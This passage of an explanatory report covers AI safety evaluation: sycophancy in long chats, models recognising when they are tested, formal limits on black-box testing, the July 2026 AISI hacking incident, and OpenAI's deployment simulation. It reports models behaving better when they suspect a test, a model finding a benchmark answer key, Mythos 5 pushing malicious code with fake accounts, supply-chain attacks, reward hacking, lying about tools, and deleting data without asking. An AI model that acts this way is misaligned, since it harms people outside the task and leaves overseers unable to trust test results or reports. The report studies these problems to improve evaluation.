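A five-turn test clearly misses many failures, though few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. The table doesn't show that models become more likely to give in as a conversation goes on, because a cumulative rate can only rise. A model with a constant 5% chance of giving in at each turn would do so in 23% of conversations by turn 5 and 72% by turn 25. Between turns 6 and 10, GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on 20 of the 75 false claims it was still resisting after turn 5. Between turns 21 and 25, it gave in on only 7 of the 42 left after turn 20. The claims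 it resisted longest may have been the ones it was most confident were false.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used shorter, more ordinary conversations, with five user messages and five replies. In 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, eight recent models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the time. Of the failures, 94% came after the first reply. This is weaker evidence for longer tests than it may seem, because four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread would put 80% of failures there. The scenarios were also written so that pressure could build.

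A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so to measure the effect of length itself, researchers need to test the same message after a short history and after a long one. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers stopped each conversation at a user's message and had a current model write the next reply. When they added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm in response to suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

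Part of such an increase could come from models copying bad replies from earlier in the conversation, so Moore and colleagues also controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. An extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

This is the best evidence for OpenAI's statement, though it has limits. Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages, so the two self-harm rates come partly from different conversations. The earlier replies also came from other models, mostly GPT-4o, and the users couldn't react to what the new model wrote.

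Results are mixed on whether sycophancy increases in longer conversations. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found it in 6.99% of responses to medical questions in multi-turn conversations and 2.53% in single-turn ones, although one model stayed below 1% in both. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found that pressure over several turns made sycophantic reasoning less common on all but one dataset. Developers have good reason to test crisis safeguards in long conversations, but they can't assume that every kind of failure becomes more likely as conversations get longer.

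### The app and the developers' interface

Tests can also differ from use in how testers reach the model. Researchers usually test a model through its API, an interface for developers, while the public uses an app or website that may add its own instructions and filters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand.

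GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat interface. GPT-5 showed slightly less through the API than in chat, so testers can't correct API results by a fixed amount. When researchers repeated a test of one API model two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as its successor, GPT-5. This independently supports OpenAI's claim that it had reduced sycophancy, though the result comes from only 14 conversations with each model. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

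### Changes to OpenAI's release process

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Outsiders can't see how the company makes these decisions, but its system cards show some of what it now measures.

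OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, gives offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a fall of 64% (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, so the offline test predicted the improvement in use fairly well. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the offline result alone could have reflected a model tuned to its test. The live results make that less likely, although OpenAI also produced those results itself.

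OpenAI also released the 15 August version of GPT-5 without tests for unhealthy emotional reliance or for replies to users with signs of psychosis or mania. It created both tests in October 2025. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version gave acceptable replies in only 50.7% of the emotional reliance cases and 27.3% of the psychosis and mania cases. The updated model scored 97.6% and 92.6%. The August scores don't represent ordinary conversations, because OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly.

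By November these tests were part of the checks before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes typical test conversations as very long, with bad replies from earlier models included. It gives no sycophancy score. Both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on emotional reliance, and OpenAI released them while it investigated.

It also warns that A/B tests are too small to measure rare harms precisely. If a harmful reply occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing none (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The April trial could therefore have missed a rare harm even with the right measure.

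OpenAI has since added simulated users who react to the model's replies. According to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), this can reveal problems that emerge only over long exchanges. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but it does not give the starting rate. The rate could have risen from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

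Outside researchers have published sycophancy rates for newer models. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, failed 27.4% of their sycophancy scenarios. When they instructed it to prioritise accuracy, the rate fell to 3.1%. But the same instruction raised its failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5% in separate scenarios that tested whether it acknowledged users' feelings appropriately. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have recorded a large improvement and missed the new problem. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without increasing cold replies, though the researchers had tuned those instructions to their own test.

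OpenAI now says that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so developers should combine tests with limited, monitored releases. The A/B test in April 2025 was already a limited release. It did not reveal the problem because OpenAI was monitoring whether users liked the model, not whether the model was flattering them.

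## AI models that recognise when they are being tested

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of this in a notice of violation dated 18 September 2015. According to the notice, the software detected tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Such readings reveal a laboratory test because the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed speed schedule while nobody turns the wheel.

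In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. ScienceBlog's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Additional Clean Air Act Violations* (2015) reports that a second notice covered cars with larger 3.0-litre engines, which emitted up to nine times the standard. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the discovery to an independent analysis. Researchers at West Virginia University had driven the cars on real roads with measuring equipment on board.

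A poor crash dummy can give the wrong reading, but the car's steel bends the same way in a laboratory as on a road. A product that can detect a test can behave differently during it, so even a perfect measurement shows only how it behaves while being tested. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to do this, and investigators could look for the switch in the code. AI developers don't normally write such a switch, but a language model can learn during training to distinguish tests from real use, and no line of code lists the cues it relies on.

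### Being able to tell, saying so and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. A model may be able to tell without saying so, and neither necessarily changes its behaviour. Researchers study the ability by asking models to sort transcripts into tests and real use, and stated belief by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, they have to change the cues or the belief and measure what the model does.

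When a model recognises a test, its safety score is wrong only if its behaviour also changes. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this change the Evaluation Differential, the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in settings like real use. Behaviour can differ even when the model doesn't recognise the test. They cite a test of sycophancy by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their message as a question. A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that how well a model detects tests and how much its behaviour shifts can diverge substantially.

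### How well models can tell

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests, in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. The score was the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents carrying out tasks. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

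Li and colleagues then tested 12 models, most of them newer, on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The two studies used different transcripts, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 could reflect easier material. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older models on the same transcripts, which is better evidence of a trend.

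These scores depend a lot on the question. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of tasks from two benchmarks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the likely motivation behind them, but more than 89% when they asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of practical work. Li and colleagues also found that every model they compared rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so the models are partly detecting writing style.

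Asking a model directly also reveals what to look for. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

### What models say, and what they leave unsaid

AI developers now report stated awareness in their system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cited by Li and colleagues, reports that it rose from 20% to 80% during training. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports it in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. The two figures come from different tests, so the lower one doesn't show that the newer model is less aware.

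Models also recognise tests more often than they say so. Anthropic used a method called a Natural Language Autoencoder to look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. It found them in about 26% of problems from a software benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. This shows that the model represents the two settings differently internally. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not measure the model's behaviour in matched real settings, so these figures don't show that recognition changed what it did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar internal distinction in all six open models it examined.

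Some of the clearest evidence that a model can recognise a test without saying so comes from one that researchers trained to do this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how the model adds type hints, which are harmless notes in computer code, only when it takes a task for a test. Researchers found cases where it added the hints without mentioning a test anywhere in its reasoning. An ordinary model has no such marker, so if its reasoning doesn't mention a test, a tester reading it can't tell whether the model recognised one.

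*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being tested during its developers' safety tests and during real use. The rates were about the same, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. A higher rate in the tests would have been a clear warning, but equal rates are reassuring only if Beam usually says so when it thinks it is being tested.

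*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a case from a 2026 Anthropic document in which a third-party evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### Changing the belief and measuring the behaviour

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained models to avoid covert actions such as hiding what they were doing from the user. Covert actions became rarer in tests, but the models also reasoned more often about being tested. To find out whether the two changes were connected, the researchers edited that reasoning. Covert actions increased when they suppressed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they inserted them.

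Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that recognition accounts for at least part of the measured improvement. That seems right, because the researchers changed the reasoning rather than just observing a correlation. But even with the suspicion removed, the test has an artificial task and no real user. The rate of covert actions in that condition may be closer to the rate in real use, but nobody has confirmed it.

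*Value Leakage* (2026) studied whether a model's own values bias its answers. One experiment added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. For almost all the models, bias fell greatly and mentions of testing rose. The paper takes this as evidence that models recognising the test without saying so is unlikely to be the cause of the bias, because in that case the note should have changed nothing. The evidence is limited, since a model could suspect a test without knowing that its behaviour was being evaluated, and the note may also work as an instruction to be careful.

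Recognising a test can raise a model's ability scores too. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred from the unusual form of the questions it was answering that they came from a benchmark. It identified the benchmark as BrowseComp, which tests web research, then found the answer key and used it. A user's own research question has no answer key to find, so success of this kind is weak evidence of how well the model would help them.

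*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work from 2025 in which researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. Safety-related behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions from one model to another, so testers can't apply a standard correction.

### How recognition shrinks a measured failure rate

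Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it judges to be real and never in those it judges to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, it can fail only in the remaining 1%, so the measured failure rate is 0.01 × 2% = 0.02%.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Measured failure rate | Failures expected in 10,000 test runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 200 |
| 50% | 1% | 100 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 20 |
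| 99% | 0.02% | 2 |

If the model also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it misbehaves in 0.95 × 2% = 1.9% of all real conversations, which is 95 times the measured rate. These recognition rates are invented but plausible, since a detector in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) labelled as tests at least 98.9% of traditional tests and 5.38% of real conversations.

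The table can also represent successive generations of a model. If one model recognises half of its tests and its successor recognises 99%, the measured rate falls from 1% to 0.02%, and the successor looks 50 times safer, even though the two are equally dangerous in cases they believe are real.

If a model fails only when it doesn't recognise a test, its measured failure rate will be too low, and discarding the runs in which it mentions being tested may barely correct this. Suppose the measured rate is 0.02%, and that out of every 100 tests the model recognises 99 but mentions this in only 9. It still recognises 90 of the 91 tests left, so the measured rate rises only to 0.022%. Dividing the original rate by the share of tests the model doesn't recognise works better in principle (0.02% / 0.01 = 2%), but a small error in that share can change the result a lot. A tester who estimated the share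 at 2% instead of 1% would get a failure rate of 1%, half the true figure.

### A formal limit on testing from outside

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves how wrong a tester can be when a model's bad behaviour depends on a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use. The trigger could be the model's belief that a case is real, or something as ordinary as snow. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that is tested in very little snow, then bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time.

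Let ε be the chance of meeting the trigger in one test and δ its chance in use. L is how much higher the failure rate is when the trigger is present, and m is the number of tests. If the tests are a random sample, then for any method of estimating the risk in use there are cases where the expected error is at least:

(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

The last factor is the chance that none of the m tests contains the trigger. Suppose it snows on one test drive in 10,000, the buyer always drives in snow, and the tester makes 1,000 drives. The car is either safe in snow or fails on 20% of snowy trips. The formula gives (1 × 0.2 / 4) × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.045, an error of 4.5 percentage points.

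About 90% of the time, the tester sees no snow, and the safe car and the dangerous one produce identical results. The best compromise is then to guess a 10% failure rate, which is 10 points too high for one car and 10 points too low for the other. Averaged over both cars, the error is therefore at least 9 points, so the general formula is cautious. More tests eventually help, but the tester needs about 30,000 drives to have a 95% chance of seeing snow at least once.

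However, a tester who thinks of snow can go and find some. If testers can choose each test based on earlier results, Srivastava's guaranteed minimum error depends on ε instead of δ. In the snow example, this makes it about 10,000 times smaller, too small to matter. To keep a large gap against such testers, Srivastava has to assume a trigger built like a cryptographic lock, which the people running the system can open but no tester can guess in a practical amount of time.

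The strong version of the limit therefore fits deliberate sabotage better than ordinary evaluation awareness. A model that has learned to spot tests by their style has no secret key, so testers may be able to write cases that it mistakes for real use. But they need more runs than the trigger's rarity alone would suggest, because a model can meet the trigger and still behave well. In the invented example above, 100 unrecognised tests would produce only two failures on average, and a tester would need about 15,000 runs in total for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

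### The UK institute's incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

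The model had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise. It treated a real person as simulated, whereas testers usually worry that a model will recognise a simulated person as fake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when the incident became public in August, the institute's researchers were not yet sure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

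In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their progress and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

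With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results make it unlikely that the model attacked because of an honest mistake about the maintainer, since correcting the mistake should then have prevented the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues instead suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep one. Whenever the researchers found a clearly invalid argument, it supported the conclusion that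 the maintainer was simulated.

The replay is itself a proxy, and Mythos 5 may have doubted the added information while it worked, even if it accepted that information when asked. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected a simulation too often to trust the results. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. Both organisations had a stake in the findings, since one ran the test and the other made the model. They have shared the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator.

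### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not attacking | Stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | under 10% |
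| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | under 10% |

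GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met obstacles or expected them, so it might attack if the attack were easier.

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5. Better training could explain this, and the newer models' reasons for holding back fit that explanation. But a model that behaved well only because it suspected a test of its conduct could give the same reasons, and the newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect one. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs, although when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was a test of its conduct.

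Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training.

Recognition would have to be nearly perfect to explain the whole drop. Suppose Mythos 5.1 would attack as often as Mythos 5 in exercises it took for real, and never in those it recognised. To bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the exercises. That is possible, but it leaves little room for error, so training probably caused part of the drop, though the calculation can't show how much. Researchers could help estimate that by suppressing the newer models' suspicions that they are being tested, as OpenAI and Apollo did, and counting the attacks again.

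### Failures found in tests that models recognise

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. It has a reason to be careful if it thinks its conduct is being examined, but if it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may conclude that nothing it does can hurt anyone. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the institute's tests of this model before its public release. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, and it attacked in 32%. Only 11% of runs lacked such a statement, so the model did both in at least 21% of all runs. The tests exposed the behaviour even though the model usually recognised that they were not real.

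Järviniemi and colleagues advise against assuming that such attacks are harmless play-acting and that the model would behave better with real targets. The attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets existed. Models also sometimes say they are in a simulation when they are in real use, as Mythos 5 did when it described a real maintainer as part of one. The rate measured in a test that the model recognises may still be higher or lower than the rate in real use.

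A model's recognition that it is being tested therefore weakens a good result more than a bad one. Under the scheme proposed by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a test can still support the claim that a model can do something harmful, because the test has shown it happening, but may not support the claim that the model does it in fewer than some percentage of real cases.

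## Forecasting a model's failures from real conversations

A test is harder to recognise when it is built from real people's past conversations. In a method called deployment simulation, OpenAI replays old ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model, counts the failures, and uses the result to forecast how often the model will fail after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, explains the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

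### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It takes a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2, cuts each one off after one of the user's messages, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Any earlier replies by GPT-5.2 stay in the conversation.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has seen before. Language models then grade every reply for each known kind of failure, following instructions the researchers fixed in advance. If 25 replies in 100,000 contain hate speech, that rate is the forecast. After the release, the same graders apply the same instructions to a sample of GPT-5.4's real conversations.

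The users here are real, unlike the simulated patients and customers in other tests, and so is their mix of requests. But they wrote their messages to a different model, and they never react to the new model's reply.

### Twenty kinds of failure

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, which reason before answering. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate speech or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others involve dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

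The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence because the researchers made them before seeing the outcomes, so they couldn't fit the forecasts to the results. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set on 6 March 2026, made the simulation more realistic, registered a second set on 20 April, and looked at the outcomes the next day. But the main GPT-5.4 forecasts still came after the model's release, and a company deciding whether to release a model needs forecasts beforehand.

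### Which failures become more common

OpenAI's usual safety tests use difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models failed. The researchers compared how often each method correctly predicted whether a kind of harmful content would become more or less common:

| Changes counted | Deployment simulation | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold, all three releases | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
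| At least 1.5-fold, GPT-5.4 only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Any size, all three releases | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

A forum post with the same title as the paper attributes the 92% and 54% figures to the GPT-5.4 study, but only 4 of the 13 changes come from that release.

The two methods disagreed on five of the larger changes, and the simulation was right each time. Three of the five concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. This is a weakness of the existing test, though harder prompts might fix it. The simulation's advantage is promising but is based on few cases.

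### The assumption that nothing changes

The simplest forecast is that a new model will fail at the same rate as the last one. Deployment simulation did not beat this forecast on the measure the researchers had registered in advance.

The measure reflects how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast rate p and K failures in N replies, the score is:

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

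Lower is better. Averaged over the 20 kinds of failure, the simulation scored slightly worse than GPT-5.2's old rates. Some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies, were:

| Failure | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
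| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Common failures have the most influence on the average. The simulation would have beaten the assumption of no change without its poor forecast for made-up facts, but it would have lost by much more without its very good forecast for lying about tools. The result is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is worse than assuming no change, and no evidence that it is better.

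OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, emphasises failures whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, 11 failures changed this much, and the simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was for 8 of them. But this selection favours the simulation, because the old rate is off by at least 1.5-fold for every failure chosen. The simulation was closer for only three of the other nine failures, and a developer can't know before release which failures will change.

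Across all 60 forecasts for the three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast. Both had a median error of about 1.5-fold.

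The simulation was more accurate than rates estimated from the difficult prompts, and was closer for six of the nine kinds of failure that both methods covered. A lead that large would arise by chance just under 5% of the time. However, the researchers had corrected a mistake in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmed. The original forecasts from 6 March were not significantly more accurate than either alternative.

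### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI considers it a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only 3.2.

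Yet in a retrospective simulation of GPT-5.1's release, the researchers' automated audit did find the same failure, calculator hacking, which OpenAI's tests at the time had not tracked. A simulation can thus reveal a new kind of failure and still badly misjudge how common it will be in a later model.

### Errors from the environment and from the sample

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from ChatGPT, for instance in how the browser works, which is a problem of fidelity. It can also be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things than they did with the old one, which is a problem of representativeness.

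To separate the effect of using older conversations from the effect of the simulated environment, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation twice, once on GPT-5.2's conversations and once on its own conversations from after the release. In the second run, the model and the conversations both match real use, so any remaining difference from the real failure rate comes from the environment or from chance. The difference between the two runs shows the effect of the older conversations.

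Suppose a failure really occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation finds 10 when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations and 15 when it replays GPT-5.2's. The environment makes the rate three times too low (10/30), and the older conversations make it 1.5 times too high (15/10). Multiplying the two gives the total error:

10/30 × 15/10 = 15/30

The forecast is half the true rate. The two errors partly cancel, so improving only the sample of conversations would make this forecast less accurate.

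In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

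This is good news for OpenAI, because it can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But the finding comes from models released a few months apart, which people probably used in similar ways. The sample could matter much more for a model with major new abilities.

The researchers also found that the rate of a typical kind of failure varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Using only the latest conversations might therefore improve the forecasts. But OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, so the weekly changes may not all come from users.

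### How realistic the conversations seem to models

The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real ones and far below the 98.9% or more for traditional tests. It often identified the traditional tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

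GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of that, while in two groups of traditional alignment tests it ranged from 1.2% to 26.8% of runs. These results make it less likely that recognising a test would distort the forecast by changing the model's behaviour, though they don't show whether it changes that behaviour.

However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, which is the easiest case. An unreleased model continues a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the change in style.

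### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on what their tools return. An agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files, and OpenAI can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems to find out whether it deletes something. The researchers instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4, replaying them with GPT-5.5. To make the simulated tool responses more realistic, they let the simulator consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only versions of online services. A judge, also a language model, then saw the real and simulated endings of a session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when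 the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-5.4 was both the tool simulator and the judge, so it may have missed faults that another model would notice. In later tests judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated sessions won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

Sessions can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rate. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself checks the rate more directly, and OpenAI describes the resulting rates of misbehaviour as just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

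OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Graders flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its replays and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Excluding the tasks where either model showed this awareness hardly changed the result, and Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags. This is only mildly reassuring, because models often recognise a test without saying so.

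One commenter in the forum discussion of the method suggested that models start to suspect they are being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. If so, an imperfect tool simulator could cause the suspicion the method is meant to avoid.

### Public conversations for outside testers

Only OpenAI has access to ChatGPT's private conversations. To test whether outsiders could use the method, the researchers repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. WildChat's users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share what they wrote.

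Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful for a rough comparison, but not for deciding whether a small difference between two models is real.

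*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, as for other failures. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of shared models, which is surprising because the conversations have so little in common with the scenarios. Ordinary failures may predict dangerous ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures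 too.

An OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's own models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but that judge was also made by OpenAI.

### Forecasts for later releases

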